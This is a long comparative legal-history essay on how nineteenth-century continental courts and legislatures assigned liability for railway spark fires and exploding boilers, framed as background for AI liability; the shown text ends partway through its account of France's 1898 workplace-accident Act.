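# How civil law courts built liability for novel machines without new statutes, and what that suggests for AI

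## Civil codes, fault and the power of judges

Civil liability is the part of private law that decides when one person must pay for harm to another. In continental Europe and the many countries that borrowed its law, the basic rules are in a civil code, a single statute that sets out the general rules of private law, including those on property, contracts, inheritance and accidents. France enacted its code in 1804, and the German code, the Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch (BGB), has been in force since 1900. Lawyers call such countries civil law countries, to distinguish them from common law countries such as England and the United States, where much of private law grew out of court decisions.

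The French code is older than the first public railway to use steam locomotives, and both codes are older than any AI system. When locomotives set fields alight, boilers burst and motor cars ran people over, courts often had only a few general sentences to apply, and from these they built rules on who pays. Some courts have begun to do the same with AI. Autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks by choosing and taking their own actions without anyone approving each step, will bring harder cases. It is an open question whether court-made rules give AI developers stronger or weaker reasons to invest in safety than a statute would. Much depends on the wording of the old codes and on what judges may do with it.

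### The five French articles

Five of the 2,281 articles in the code of 1804 dealt with harm outside contract (Cuvelier, de Callataÿ and Delforge, 2021, *L'absence de principe général de responsabilité du fait d'autrui en matière aquilienne*). Under article 1382, anyone whose fault causes damage to another must repair it. Article 1383 extends this to negligence and imprudence. Together they form a general clause, a broadly worded rule that courts can apply to situations the drafters did not foresee. The other three articles concern liability for harm caused by someone or something else.

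| 1804 | Now | Who answers, and for what | Defence in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1382 | 1240 | Anyone, for damage through his fault | None needed: the victim must prove fault |
| 1383 | 1241 | Anyone, for damage through his negligence or imprudence | The same |
| 1384, opening paragraph | 1242 | Anyone, for persons he must answer for and things in his custody | None |
| 1384, remainder | 1242 | Parents for minor children at home; masters for servants and employees at work; teachers and craftsmen for pupils and apprentices | Parents, teachers and craftsmen may prove that they could not prevent the act; masters may not |
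| 1385 | 1243 | The owner or user of an animal, even one that has escaped | None |
| 1386 | 1244 | The owner of a building that collapses through bad maintenance or a construction defect | None |

The new numbers date from 1 October 2016. Parliament has amended the details of article 1384 several times. It added a special rule on fires in 1922 and changed the paragraph on parents as recently as June 2025, an amendment that Scattolin (2025) discusses in *Loi n° 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025*. The opening paragraph has kept its wording, which readers can check by comparing the original edition, reproduced by Criminocorpus in *Le code civil* (2024), with the official online text, Légifrance's *Code civil*.

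That paragraph is the most important text in the French story. It makes a person liable for his own acts, for the acts of those he must answer for, and for the act "of things that one has under one's guard", in the translation of the *Background Notes on the Blieck Case*, a teaching text on a French ruling of 1991. It can be read either as a full rule of its own, which the later paragraphs illustrate, or as merely an introduction to the cases that follow.

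For most of the nineteenth century, lawyers read the paragraph as an introduction to the rules that followed it, and they had decent reasons, including the layout. The paragraph mentions persons and things, and a list of persons and two articles on animals and buildings follow it. Those two articles would have been largely redundant if everyone already answered for every thing in his custody. The article on buildings would even have been perverse, since it requires the victim to show bad maintenance or a construction defect before the owner pays.

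Cuvelier and colleagues also found nothing in the drafting papers to suggest that the paragraph was more than a transition from liability for one's own fault to the exceptions. Treilhard, who presented the text to the legislature, stressed that liability for other people had to stay within strict limits. Tarrible, another speaker in the debates, held that damage caused by nobody's fault is the work of fate, and that each person must bear his share of it. This reading of the paragraph is still open to argument, since the Belgian scholar Jean-François Romain interprets the history differently and Pothier, the eighteenth-century jurist whose work the drafters drew on, did not treat the list of responsible persons as closed.

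Lawyers seeking compensation for victims of machine accidents first tried to stretch article 1386, arguing that its rule for buildings illustrated a wider principle, and a Paris court agreed in 1877. They would have had no reason to do this if they had believed that article 1384 already contained a rule about things. The highest civil court dropped the old reading of article 1384 in 1896, in the *Teffaine* case about an exploding boiler. The positions are now reversed. *Proposition de loi portant abrogation du deuxième alinéa de l'article 1242* (Warsmann, 2025), a bill before the National Assembly, treats the article's opening paragraph as the main basis of liability for things, and proposes to repeal the article on buildings because the proof it requires puts victims at a disadvantage.

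### The German list

Around 1800 an unrestricted clause of liability for fault was the state of the art in Europe, according to Jansen in *The development of legal doctrine in Europe*; Prussia adopted one in 1794 and Austria in 1811. A century later the German drafters considered such a clause and rejected it, as Giliker (2008) notes in *Codifying Tort Law*. They instead listed specific grounds for liability. Under §823(1) of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, a person must pay compensation if he intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another's "life, body, health, freedom, property or another right". Under §823(2) he must also pay if he breaches a statute meant to protect the victim, but only if he was at fault, even where the statute can be breached without fault.

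Suppose a machine bursts because its owner was careless. It breaks a passer-by's leg, wrecks a parked van and closes the street, so that a café loses a week's takings. The passer-by and the van's owner can recover under either code. French lawyers have always understood article 1382 to cover purely financial losses like the café's, so in France the café need only prove fault, damage and a causal link. In Germany it will struggle to bring its loss within the code's list of protected interests. This difference matters for AI because much of the harm that software does is purely financial.

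Both provisions base liability on fault. German courts also hold that strict liability exists only where a statute provides for it, a position known as the enumeration principle.

### Three standards for one explosion

Suppose a laundry buys a steam boiler from a good maker, follows the manual and has the boiler inspected every year. The boiler still explodes and injures a passer-by, because of a flaw deep in the metal that no inspection could have found.

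Under fault liability, the owner pays only if the victim proves that he failed to act as a careful person would. Here he was careful, so she bears the loss herself unless she can show that the maker was at fault.

With a reversed burden of proof, fault is still required, but the owner must prove that he was not at fault. Here he produces his inspection reports and avoids liability, as before. The outcome changes when evidence is missing. If the explosion destroyed the boiler and the owner kept no records, nobody can tell whether he was careful, so the victim loses under ordinary fault liability but wins when the burden is reversed. The code of 1804 already placed this burden on parents, teachers and craftsmen.

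Under strict liability, the owner pays even if he took every reasonable care, subject to a few defences. The usual defences are fault on the victim's side and force majeure, an outside event that could be neither foreseen nor avoided. An exceptional flood might qualify as force majeure, but a flaw in the owner's boiler does not, however well hidden, because it does not come from outside.

The drafters of 1804 were familiar with strict liability. Bertrand de Greuille, reporting on the draft to the Tribunate, one of the assemblies that examined it, explained that masters could never plead that they had been unable to prevent the harm their servants did. He argued partly from profit, since the damage came from service that profited the master, and partly from fault, since the master had trusted the wrong people.

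Judges can move from one standard of liability to another without any change in the code. In *Montagnier v. Leydon* (1885), a man had been hurt by flints that a mule knocked off the top of a wall. The court of appeal cleared Leydon, who had charge of the mule, because he had not been careless. The Cour de cassation quashed that judgment, holding that liability for animals rests on a presumption of fault, which the owner can rebut only by proving a chance event or a fault of the victim. Because even proof of perfect care does not rebut this presumption, it is in effect strict liability. The judges supplied the presumption and the two defences, as article 1385 contains none of them.

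The standard of fault has also changed over time. Before the codes, Jansen writes, European jurists held people liable for the slightest fault, a standard that only someone "more diligent than diligent" could meet. German jurists taught that a man who dropped a teacup because a gunshot startled him was at fault. The French jurist Domat thought a fire could never escape unless somebody was at fault. On that view, the owner of the boiler might well have had to pay damages, and nobody would have called this strict liability.

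### What a judge may do

Two short articles at the front of the French code shape the judge's role. Under article 4, as reproduced by Criminocorpus, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. A court hearing its first case about a boiler explosion therefore cannot tell the victim's widow to wait for a statute. In the years before the code, French courts had done something close to this, referring litigants to the legislature whenever they found a gap in the law.

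Article 5, by contrast, forbids judges to decide cases by way of general and regulatory provisions. The textbook *Institutions juridictionnelles* traces the ban to the parlements, the high courts of the old monarchy, which used to issue general rulings and considered themselves partners in legislation. It cites two decisions of the Cour de cassation. In 1955 the court censured a lower court for refusing to go beyond its "usual maximum" in a certain type of case, and in 1957 it censured a tribunal for laying down how a procedure should run in future. A judge who orders one owner to pay for damage done by his boiler therefore may not announce that all boiler owners must pay from now on.

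No earlier ruling formally binds a French court, unlike under common law precedent. But Portalis, Tronchet and colleagues, who drafted the Civil Code, wrote in their 1801 *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code* that foreseeing everything was "a goal impossible to attain". They left judges free to interpret the law and fill its gaps, and withheld only the power to settle doubts by general rules. Where there was no specific enactment, they wrote, "an unbroken succession of similar rulings" would serve as law.

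A succession of rulings gets that force mostly from the hierarchy of the courts. The Cour de cassation reviews whether a judgment conforms to the law, without retrying the facts, and either rejects the appeal or quashes the judgment and sends the case to another court. Under a statute of 1837, if that court resists and its judgment is quashed on the same grounds, the case goes to a further court, which must follow the Cour de cassation on the point of law. This obligation covers only the one dispute, but other courts can expect the same treatment if they resist. In a guide to its own rulings, the Cour de cassation (2009) describes its essential task as securing a uniform interpretation of the law, and puts the quashing rate at about 30 percent of civil appeals. Lawyers advise clients and insurers set premiums on the basis of its rulings, and most disputes never reach a judge. The court was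 still applying the two defences from the mule case more than a century later, in only slightly different words.

The style of the rulings helps too. The court cites an article, states the rule as though it were the article's meaning, and applies it. By its own account, it does not explain why it prefers one interpretation to another, which scholars have often criticised. This style suited the nineteenth century. According to *The Jurists*, a history of legal scholarship, French jurists had by then quietly abandoned Portalis's view and looked for the law in the code alone, so a new rule had to be based on an existing article.

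The wording of article 1384 does not dictate the result, however. Belgium inherited the same article, and in 1904 its highest court followed the French in reading it as a general liability for things, though only for defective ones. In 1997 the Belgian court refused to find a matching liability for the acts of other people, a step the French court had taken in 1991. It reasoned partly that this was a matter for the legislature. Cuvelier and colleagues reasonably find this hard to reconcile with the court's own earlier decision on things. Judges choose how far to go according to how they see their own role, and two courts with identical texts can choose differently.

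Rules of this kind have a weakness that most statutes lack, because a new interpretation normally applies to the case at hand and to others already pending, and so to people who acted under the old one. The Cour de cassation gives this as one reason for moving in small steps and avoiding spectacular reversals, and it has occasionally limited the retroactive effect of a new ruling, as in 2004 and 2006. Parliament can overrule the judges or write their rules into law at any time. It codified the rule on excessive nuisance between neighbours, which courts had developed alone, as article 1253 of the code, through a bill that the Assemblée nationale examined in 2023 and that became law in 2024.

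### Four ways to make the owner pay

Courts that had only general articles to apply and wanted to compensate the victims of a new machine used four techniques. Some broadened the idea of fault, demanding so much care that a defendant who had taken every usual precaution still counted as careless. Some used property law, treating the damage as an intrusion on a neighbour's land for which the operator owed payment even if his business was lawful and well run. French judges reinterpreted an old provision, the opening paragraph of article 1384, as a rule in its own right. Other courts shifted the burden of proof, so the defendant, who knew the machine, had to show he had not been at fault.

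## Sparks from steam locomotives, 1838 to 1915

Courts used all four techniques on one kind of accident, fires started by sparks from steam locomotives. The draught in a locomotive's chimney throws out glowing cinders of coal, and in a dry summer a single cinder can set fire to ripe grain beside the track. Companies fitted devices to catch the sparks, but even the best let some through. A farmer could therefore lose his harvest even if the engine was sound, the driver was careful and the equipment was the best on the market, and under ordinary fault liability he would have had no claim.

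Sparks from steam locomotives caused fires wherever railways ran, so courts with different codes had to deal with almost the same facts. *Technological Change and the Development of Liability for Fault*, Martín-Casals's introduction to a comparative study of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, treats the escaping spark as the standard example of the conflict between industry and traditional land use.

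### Why landowners asked for money

An owner whose neighbour keeps interfering with his land would normally ask a court to order the neighbour to stop. Roman law had an action for this, the *actio negatoria*, which German courts still applied in the nineteenth century and which survives in §1004 of the German Civil Code. The owner does not have to prove fault, because he only wants the interference to end.

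This action failed against railways. A public authority had licensed each line, and in most countries the courts held that a private person could not stop what the authority had expressly allowed. Landowners sued for damages instead, which raised the question of whether a licence to run trains also allowed a railway to burn crops without paying for them.

The Heidelberg law professor Mittermaier, in *Ueber die Haftungspflicht der Eisenbahnen*, complained around 1858 that German judges were deciding railway cases with Roman maxims that were not written with railways in mind. He thought judges leaned unintentionally, some towards protecting an enterprise that the public needed and others towards the private rights of the people it harmed. The answer also depended on the place, since Germany was not yet one state and its territories variously applied Roman-based common law, the French code or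 the Prussian code. He advised his colleagues to study English and American decisions, of which three American handbooks covered more than a thousand.

### From fault to expropriation in Germany

In 1853 the court of appeal in Munich held a railway company liable because it thought only a negligent employee or inadequate precautions could explain the sparks. The judges still required fault but treated the harm itself as proof of it. That inference was wrong if even the best equipment lets some sparks through, and a company with good engineers as witnesses might have argued this.

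In 1861, judges in Munich held that "the operation of a locomotive as such is necessarily a culpable act". Read literally, this meant that a railway company committed a wrong every time it ran a locomotive, even though the state had licensed it to do so. Martín-Casals concedes that such a decision looks nonsensical today, but he thinks it made sense to judges who still mixed fault with property law and could treat serious harm to a neighbour's land as a wrong in itself.

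In another German ruling, from 1859, the court had already given a better reason. It held that neither the licence nor state-of-the-art equipment gave the company a defence, and it compared the landowner to someone whose land the state had expropriated. That comparison takes the case out of accident law, because an expropriated owner receives money for giving something up for the public benefit, whether or not the railway was careless. German lawyers call this type of claim *Aufopferung*, meaning sacrifice.

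The Reichsgericht, the supreme court of the German Empire, ruled similarly on 7 December 1886. It made the company pay even though it expressly found that the company was not at fault. Brüggemeier (2012), in *Risk and Strict Liability*, describes this finding as the clear opposite of the Munich ruling of 1861. The judges reasoned that the licence had taken away the landowner's normal right to stop the interference, so denying him compensation as well would be a hidden expropriation.

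The civil code of 1900 did not provide for damages in this situation, but the Reichsgericht kept to its rule in two decisions of 1904 and explained why. If the railway had not been licensed, the landowner could have obtained an order under §1004. The licence took that remedy away, so he would have had no protection unless he was paid. The payment replaced a remedy that had never required fault, so it did not require fault either. In 1959 the legislature added a rule on compensation between neighbours to §906 of the code, more than half a century after the judges had begun to award it.

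German courts could use the property argument to make a railway pay without fault while still holding that only a statute could create strict liability, because in form they were not awarding damages for an accident. The argument protected only people who owned land near the line and had therefore lost a right to stop the trains. A walker burnt by a cinder had no such right, but could rely on the Imperial Liability Act of 1871, which made railways liable without fault for death and injury. The Act did not cover damage to property, so outside Prussia burnt crops remained a matter for the general law.

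In Switzerland a landowner lost on similar facts. On a stormy afternoon in May 1892 a fire destroyed or damaged about two and a half hectares of young pine and spruce in the municipal forest of Bülach. The Bundesgericht, the Swiss federal court, recorded in its 1894 judgment that the fire broke out some 15 metres from an embankment of the Nordostbahn. The claimant relied on slag found beside the line, which had evidently been glowing a few hours earlier, and on the fact that the children of the nearest village had all been at school. It did not allege carelessness. The court dismissed the claim. According to Omnilex's *Railway fire damage requires fault absent statutory strict liability*, a database entry on the case, the judges held that one railway statute dealt only with railway construction, and that the other made companies liable for damage to outsiders' property only in listed situations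 or on proof of fault. Once the court had treated the claim as one for an accident, the lack of a statutory basis for liability was enough to defeat it.

### Italy and France

Italian courts in the 1860s still nominally required fault. Some treated the sparks as proof that the precautions were defective. Others presumed that the company was at fault and accepted only force majeure or the victim's own negligence as a defence, the same two defences that the French court accepted in the mule case two decades later.

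On 12 March 1877 the court of appeal in Florence relied on property rights instead. It declared property "sacred and inviolable, both for private individuals and for the State", and held that nobody had to bear a loss of it without just compensation, even for works of public interest. The railway's licence did not include a right to set the neighbours' land on fire. The compensation the company had paid in advance covered only current and permanent damage, and fire damage was neither.

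The Court of Cassation in Florence, then one of several supreme courts in Italy, took up the idea again on 18 May 1914. It added that only a statute could limit property in this way, so the railway's intrusion was a civil wrong. Courts in Naples (1911) and Bologna (1914) reached similar results, usually by mixing property and fault in the same way.

That mixture of grounds was a weakness. If the railway is compensating for a lawful interference, it has done nothing wrong and fault is irrelevant, as the Reichsgericht recognised. If it has committed a civil wrong, the ordinary rules require fault. In 1915 the Italian courts reversed their position, and from then on most of them genuinely required fault. A farmer whose wheat burned in 1916 had a worse claim than his neighbour had had in 1914, although the 1865 code was still in force.

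French judges also began from relations between neighbours. In 1820 a court in Metz said it would be unjust for an owner to be suddenly harmed by the way his neighbour used his property. On 3 December 1860 the Cour de cassation held that exercising a property right stops being legitimate, and becomes a fault, once it seriously harms a neighbour's right. The fault lay in the effects of an unusually troublesome industry, not in starting it. Landowners could therefore recover for burnt crops even if the railway company had done everything possible to prevent the fire. This was an early version of the doctrine of excessive nuisance between neighbours.

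After the *Teffaine* ruling of 1896 on an exploding boiler, French landowners no longer had to argue that damage from sparks was out of the ordinary between neighbours. On 6 May 1902 the court of appeal in Toulouse held a railway company liable under the opening paragraph of article 1384, although the locomotive carried equipment to stop sparks and nobody had proved negligence. It was enough that a thing in the company's custody had caused the harm. Since article 1384 does not mention land, the owner of a hay cart passing on the road could have made the same claim.

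### The Prussian Railway Act of 1838

Prussia established railway liability by statute rather than leaving it to the courts. It passed its Railway Act four days after its first line opened, when the whole network was about 34 kilometres between Berlin and Potsdam. Under §25, the company was liable for all damage that occurred during transport to the people and goods it carried, and to other people and their goods. It could escape liability only by proving that the victim was at fault or that an unavoidable outside event had caused the damage. §25 also stated that the dangerous nature of railways did not count as such an event. Without this provision, a company could have argued that no one can run a steam engine without sparks and that a fire was therefore unavoidable.

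The responsible minister had at first wanted only a presumption of fault. The stricter version owed much to Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German scholar of Roman law, whom the Prussian State Council had asked for an opinion. Savigny had shown no interest in liability without fault in his academic work, but for the railways he drew on the Roman rule that shipmasters, innkeepers and stable keepers were liable for their customers' goods regardless of fault. He reasoned that a railway's relationship to its passengers was like an innkeeper's to his guests.

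An argument based on a duty to guests did not cover landowners beside the track, so Savigny needed another one for them. Often no one was at fault for a spark or could have prevented the fire, so he thought the company should pay unless the claimant had contributed to the damage or force majeure had caused it.

Savigny then had to explain why the owners of factories and steamboats, with equally dangerous machines, should remain under fault liability. He answered that a railway stretches over such distances that precautions cannot make it safe. Leaving the risk with people along the line would expropriate them without compensation, for the company's benefit. The state had already expropriated land for the railways, and Savigny regarded strict liability as a fair return. The Reichsgericht applied much the same reasoning half a century later without a statute.

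In practice the Act gave landowners much less than its wording suggests, partly because the victim's own negligence could defeat the whole claim. A farmer who had been even slightly careless, say by stacking straw too near the line, could get nothing. The civil code of 1900 replaced this rule with a proportional reduction, but in 1906 the Reichsgericht kept the old rule for claims under §25. It lasted until 1940, when a new statute on railway damage to property replaced §25.

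At first, companies could also exclude their liability under the Act by contract. They regularly did so with passengers and, once the courts had applied §25 to railway workers, with employees too. The general commercial code of 1861 ended this for transport contracts, and a supplementary Prussian statute of 3 May 1869 ended it for everyone else.

The courts refused compensation for consequential losses and rejected claims from landowners who had been through expropriation proceedings or had a contract with the railway. Brüggemeier suggests reading this as an early form of the argument, made famous by the economist Ronald Coase in 1960, that people who can bargain with each other will settle through the price who bears a harm. On this reading, an owner who sold a strip of land to the railway could have charged for the future risk of fire. That is generous to the courts, because the company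 could take the land anyway and early sellers had no experience of living beside a steam railway from which to estimate the risk. The Florence judges of 1877 were more convincing when they held that the money paid in advance did not cover fires.

Prussian courts rejected most landowners' claims on various grounds. Mittermaier also mentions a Prussian refusal to compensate the owner of a house that had lost value because of ash and coal dust, and reports that the point was much disputed. The same courts extended §25 to injured railway workers, whom its drafters had considered, if at all, only as people who might cause accidents. So even with a statute, Prussian judges made law by narrowing its protection for landowners and widening it for workers.

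### Liability and the growth of the network

If heavy liability had deterred investors, less track should have been built. Martín-Casals gives track lengths for four countries, though for different years.

| Country | Who usually bore spark damage in law | Earlier length | Later length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The railway: by statute in Prussia, mostly by court rulings elsewhere | 61 km (1835/36) | almost 43,000 km (1879) |
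| France | The railway | 3,546 km (1852) | 17,440 km (1870) |
| Italy | The railway, until 1915 | 2,521 km (1861) | 7,780 km (1876) |
| Spain | The landowner, unless the railway was at fault | about 220 km (1850) | about 9,000 km (mid-1880s) |

Prussia had no railways in 1835, but by 1879 it had almost 27,000 kilometres of Germany's network, roughly in line with its share of the empire's territory. Brüggemeier concludes that the Act did not hinder the rapid growth of the Prussian network. The figures at least rule out the strongest fear, that no one would build railways under strict liability. Spain built slowly, even though its courts were the most favourable to railways of the four.

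The track figures show little beyond that. Prussia annexed Hanover and several other states in 1866, so companies had built part of Prussia's track under different law. The Prussian state also often invested in the lines itself and wanted them for moving troops. The figures don't isolate the cost of liability, which was probably small if the courts rejected most landowners' claims and companies could contract out of others until the 1860s. We can learn little from a strict rule that courts seldom enforced about how investors would react to one enforced in full. Track length also doesn't measure how carefully companies ran their trains, or whether lawsuits led them to fit better spark arresters.

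### Did the law subsidise the railways?

Historians disagree about whether the law favoured railways or landowners. If landowners can recover only by proving fault, they bear part of the cost of the railway, and the rule works as a hidden subsidy to industry. England comes closest to this. After *R v Pease* (1832), landowners could not sue for nuisance over a railway that Parliament had authorised, and had to prove negligence, which was difficult and expensive. The judge Lord Bramwell objected that an activity should bear all the costs it creates for society. Parliament did not let farmers claim for burnt crops without proof of fault until 1905, and then only up to £100, which was apparently enough in 99 per cent of cases.

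In Prussia, by contrast, the historian John Kleeberg called the Act of 1838 "a law designed to benefit the landowning Junkers", the rural nobility. Yet he did not think it hurt the railways much, if NPRI's *How a Prussian Junker's power obsessions framed modern work comp systems* reports him correctly. On that account the existing companies were already profitable and bought insurance, while the prospect of strict liability discouraged new competitors and so protected the existing companies' profits. This is plausible, but the article offers no figures for it, and NPRI is a free-market think tank that is attacking compulsory workers' insurance in the piece. The claim about insurance also fits badly with Brüggemeier's finding that liability insurance became a separate branch of the German insurance industry largely because of the Act of 1871.

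Martín-Casals considers both stories too simple. He thinks none of the solutions seems to have been meant to subsidise the new industry or adapt private law to businessmen's needs, although all of them left room for the railways to expand. He points out that courts in the same country and period contradicted one another, which is hard to reconcile with any policy. Even the English landowners were not simply victims, since the companies had paid them very high prices for their land. He also cites the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà, who observed that courts could have used fault to favour industry but instead did their best to reduce the role of fault.

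The American evidence is similar. James Ely, a historian of American railway law, found no consistent bias for or against the companies. Davies reports in *American Legal Revolutions and How They Happen* that Ely called the search for consistency "futile".

The order of events also supports Martín-Casals. If courts had wanted to protect a young industry, they would have been lenient at first and stricter once it was established. Italian courts did the reverse. They made railways pay without proof of fault from the 1860s and returned to requiring fault in 1915, when the network was half a century old. *The evolution of the German tort law in the 19th century*, an economic study, offers a simpler explanation, attributing changes in the law to the losses that new technologies impose on outsiders and to the inventiveness of the people involved. Farmers with burnt fields kept suing, and eventually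 a lawyer or judge thought of the rules on innkeepers or expropriation.

But Martín-Casals addresses whether anyone intended to subsidize the railways, and a subsidy can exist without that intent. Bramwell objected to who ended up paying. Savigny wanted the railways to pay for the fires they caused, and the statute he helped write explicitly made them liable. Yet whenever a Prussian court rejected a landowner's claim because he had been slightly careless or because of an old contract of sale, the landowner had to bear the loss himself.

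## How an exploding boiler led French courts to liability for things

For most of the nineteenth century, a worker in France who lost an arm to his employer's machine had to prove under article 1382 of the civil code that his employer was at fault. He could not base his claim on owning land, as a farmer whose wheat burned beside a railway could, because the machine had not intruded on anything he owned.

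### What an injured worker had to prove

Even this claim was fairly new. Hordern writes in *Le droit des accidents du travail au XIXe siècle* that some courts of appeal gave injured workers nothing between 1836 and 1839. They reasoned that employer and worker had only exchanged a wage for a service, and that the worker had accepted the dangers of the job along with the pay. On 21 June 1841 the Cour de cassation held that article 1382 did apply between employers and workers.

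A worker who could not give complete and direct proof of the fault still lost. Such proof was especially hard to find after a boiler explosion, which could kill the witnesses and destroy the part that had failed, and whatever remained lay on the employer's premises. In many accidents there was probably no fault to find. Two reports to the Chamber of Deputies put the share of such accidents at 68 percent in 1887 and 55 percent in 1898. At Nantes the authorities classed more than three quarters of 662 accidents between 1880 and 1894 as accidental. Hordern thinks that about nine in ten victims received nothing, counting those who had been slightly careless themselves and families who were afraid to go to court. His figure is a guess, and the two reports were part of a debate about a new law, but even on the lowest estimate most victims had no claim.

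The ordinary rule could work well when the evidence survived. In May 1894 a new steam engine at the Boël works in La Louvière, Belgium, had made barely half a turn when a cast-iron cover broke and a piece of it fatally injured Adolphe Dufer, who was in charge of repairs. Two engineers conducting official inquiries examined the fractures while they were fresh. In places they found only a few millimetres of sound iron, and one of them calculated that the cover was about half as thick as it should have been. In June 1896 the Tribunal de Mons ordered the engine's maker, whose workmen were still running the machine, to pay Dufer's widow and daughter 50,000 francs. The maker's staff had got the thickness wrong and used a visibly flawed part.

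Few families had evidence like that. French judges who wanted to help the others took a broad view of what counted as fault, which led to contradictory rulings and satisfied neither employers nor workers. Some lawyers argued instead that the employment contract obliged the employer to return the worker as sound as he had received him. The employer, rather than the worker, would then have had to prove who was not at fault, but a worker would still have received nothing when an accident was nobody's fault.

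### An idea from Brussels

By 1870 lawyers had ignored the words about things in article 1384 for some sixty-five years. Piret (1958), in *La responsabilité du fait des choses inanimées*, credits the discovery of those words to Faider, a deputy public prosecutor in Brussels, where the same code applied. After a boiler exploded and killed or injured many workers, Faider argued that the law presumed the employer to be at fault because he was the boiler's custodian.

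The Brussels court of first instance agreed on 31 May 1871. It reasoned that an owner has both the right and the duty to supervise and direct his property, so it is natural to presume he is at fault as soon as the thing does harm. The court of appeal also made the employer compensate the workers, but it dropped this reasoning and relied instead on faults that, according to Piret, it found only "with great efforts".

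François Laurent, a leading Belgian jurist, vigorously defended the argument in 1876. The Belgian Cour de cassation rejected it in 1889 and required the victim to prove fault. In *Les responsabilités du fait des choses*, a chapter of a Belgian manual, Pütz (2022) describes Laurent's work as the inspiration for the French case law that began with *Teffaine*.

### The steam tug

Guissez and Cousin owned a steam tug whose engine Oriolle had built. The engine exploded and killed Teffaine, a crew member. His widow sued the owners for herself and the couple's young children, and the owners brought Oriolle into the case, as Feldman recounts in *Guissez, Cousin & Oriolle v. Teffaine*, a short summary for law students.

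In this case the explosion had not destroyed the evidence. The first court found that a badly welded pipe had caused the accident and that Teffaine had done nothing wrong. It still ruled for the owners, because his widow could not show that they were at fault. The Paris court of appeal reversed this decision, ordering the owners to pay the widow and Oriolle to reimburse them. Before the Cour de cassation, the Ministry of Justice argued against the widow, because it feared how far such a ruling would reach.

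On 16 June 1896 the Cour de cassation upheld the award under the first paragraph of article 1384. The lower judges had found a construction defect in the engine. Because this was not an outside event, the owners could not plead chance or force majeure. They were liable to the widow for a thing in their custody, even if they proved that the builder was at fault or that the defect was hidden.

The last two points make sense if liability follows from custody rather than carelessness. The builder's fault mattered only between him and the owners, who could recover from him what they had paid. The widow did not have to find out who had made the weld, and she would not bear the loss if that firm went bankrupt. The hidden defect showed only that the owners had been careful, which would have freed them under article 1382.

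The Conseil d'État, the highest French administrative court, had compensated a worker in this way a year before the civil judges did. *Case Cames* (1895) concerned a workman at the state arsenal in Tarbes. A splinter of metal from a power-hammer had permanently disabled his left hand. He had not been careless, and the judges held that the state owed him an annual payment. Administrative courts did not have to apply the civil code, so they did not need to base this result on one of its articles. But until *Teffaine*, a man in a private factory could receive nothing for the same injury from the same kind of machine.

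### What the judges left open

Piret describes the 1896 ruling as presuming that the custodian was at fault. That description fits the result no better than it did in the 1885 mule case, because even showing that the defect was hidden, about the best proof of care an owner can offer, was no defence.

The uncertainty made it hard to tell when the rule applied and to whom. If the rule was about fault in looking after something, it should cover only things that need looking after because they are dangerous, and the Cour de cassation still described it that way in 1927. Lawyers also disagreed about whether article 1384 applied when a person was operating the machine, since the operator, rather than the machine, could then be said to have caused the harm. It was unclear whether "things" included land or objects that did not move, and who the custodian was if the owner had lent or hired out the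 thing.

The tug's engine was defective, so the judges did not have to decide whether the owner of a sound machine would also be liable. That question mattered more than the others, because most machines that injure people are in good order. The full court did not answer it until 1930, in *Jand'heur*, a case about a lorry.

### Risk instead of fault

Within about two years of the ruling, the French law professors Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand each published a study offering a theory that would explain the result without a fiction of fault. They argued that a person who uses a thing for profit creates a risk for others and should bear the loss when that risk materialises. On this view, as Hordern summarises it, a court asks who should carry the loss instead of who did wrong.

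Applied to the tug, the argument would be that explosions are a cost of towing, like coal, because some engines will explode however careful everyone is. The owners earned money by towing and could include that cost in their prices, which a crewman's widow could not do. The drafters of 1804 had also used profit as a reason for liability, but only when discussing masters and servants.

Wester-Ouisse, Taylor and Fairgrieve (2018), in *Risk and French Private Law*, call this the most significant theoretical debate about risk in the history of French law. For Saleilles it was part of a larger complaint about the code, which he thought unsuited to an industrial society. *Le droit à l'épreuve de la société* (1999), a study of his thought, quotes him as saying that the code's drafters began with philosophy and looked "up, into the clouds", before describing what should happen on earth.

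Saleilles and Josserand believed that the Cour de cassation had adopted their risk theory. René Savatier agreed, while Paul Esmein thought the court was relying on both risk and fault. Piret thought it had never given up fault. In his view, a custodian has a duty to keep the thing from escaping his control and doing harm, and he is at fault if he fails, whatever the reason. He cites a 1947 decision in which the court refused to hold a mentally ill custodian liable. This is good evidence that the judges saw their rule as based on fault, because the custodian's state of mind would be irrelevant if he were paying for a risk. But a custodian who can be at fault however careful he was is at fault only in name, and a crewman's widow receives the same payment under either theory.

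The drafters of the 1804 Civil Code probably did not intend to create liability for things without proof of fault. The Cour d'appel de Liége made this objection in November 1898, when it rejected an accident claim against the Belgian state. It reasoned that such liability would have broken with legal tradition, so the drafters would have had to enact it expressly. The same paragraph of the Code also covers a person's own acts and the acts of other people. Since a victim had to prove somebody's fault in those two situations, the judges saw no reason to exempt him when a thing caused the harm.

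This argument is hard to fault as history. The best answer comes from Pütz, who argues that the articles on animals and buildings seemed to cover the dangers of 1804, when the country was still mostly agrarian. If so, the drafters never considered the victims of boilers, and so never decided to deny them compensation. That doesn't settle who should fill the gap. The Liège judges acknowledged that industrial progress had increased the number of unforeseeable accidents. They thought this might deserve the legislature's attention, but that courts should not prepare the way for legislation.

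### The Act of 9 April 1898

The French legislature had been working on the problem since 1880, when Martin Nadaud, a deputy who had been a manual worker, proposed that an employer should pay unless he proved that the victim was at fault. For eighteen years the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate passed bills back and forth. By the 1890s the main dispute was over compulsory insurance, which the Senate resisted. *Teffaine* was decided during this deadlock. On 9 April 1898, with the session about to end, the Chamber adopted a compromise unanimously and without debate.

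The Act covered building, factories, mines, transport and any business that used explosives or a machine driven by something other than people or animals. A worker in one of these trades no longer had to prove fault, a defect or anything else about the cause of an accident. If an accident at work kept him from working for more than four days, his employer owed him fixed amounts, which *Loi du 9 avril 1898*, in the Bulletin de l'Inspection du travail, lists.

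| Consequence of the accident | What the employer owed |
|---|---|
| Total and permanent incapacity | A pension of two thirds of the annual wage |
| Partial and permanent incapacity | A pension of half the fall in wages |
| Temporary incapacity | Half the daily wage from the fifth day |
| Death: surviving spouse | A pension of 20 percent of the annual wage |
| Death: children under 16 with one surviving parent | 15 percent for one child, rising to 40 percent for four or more |

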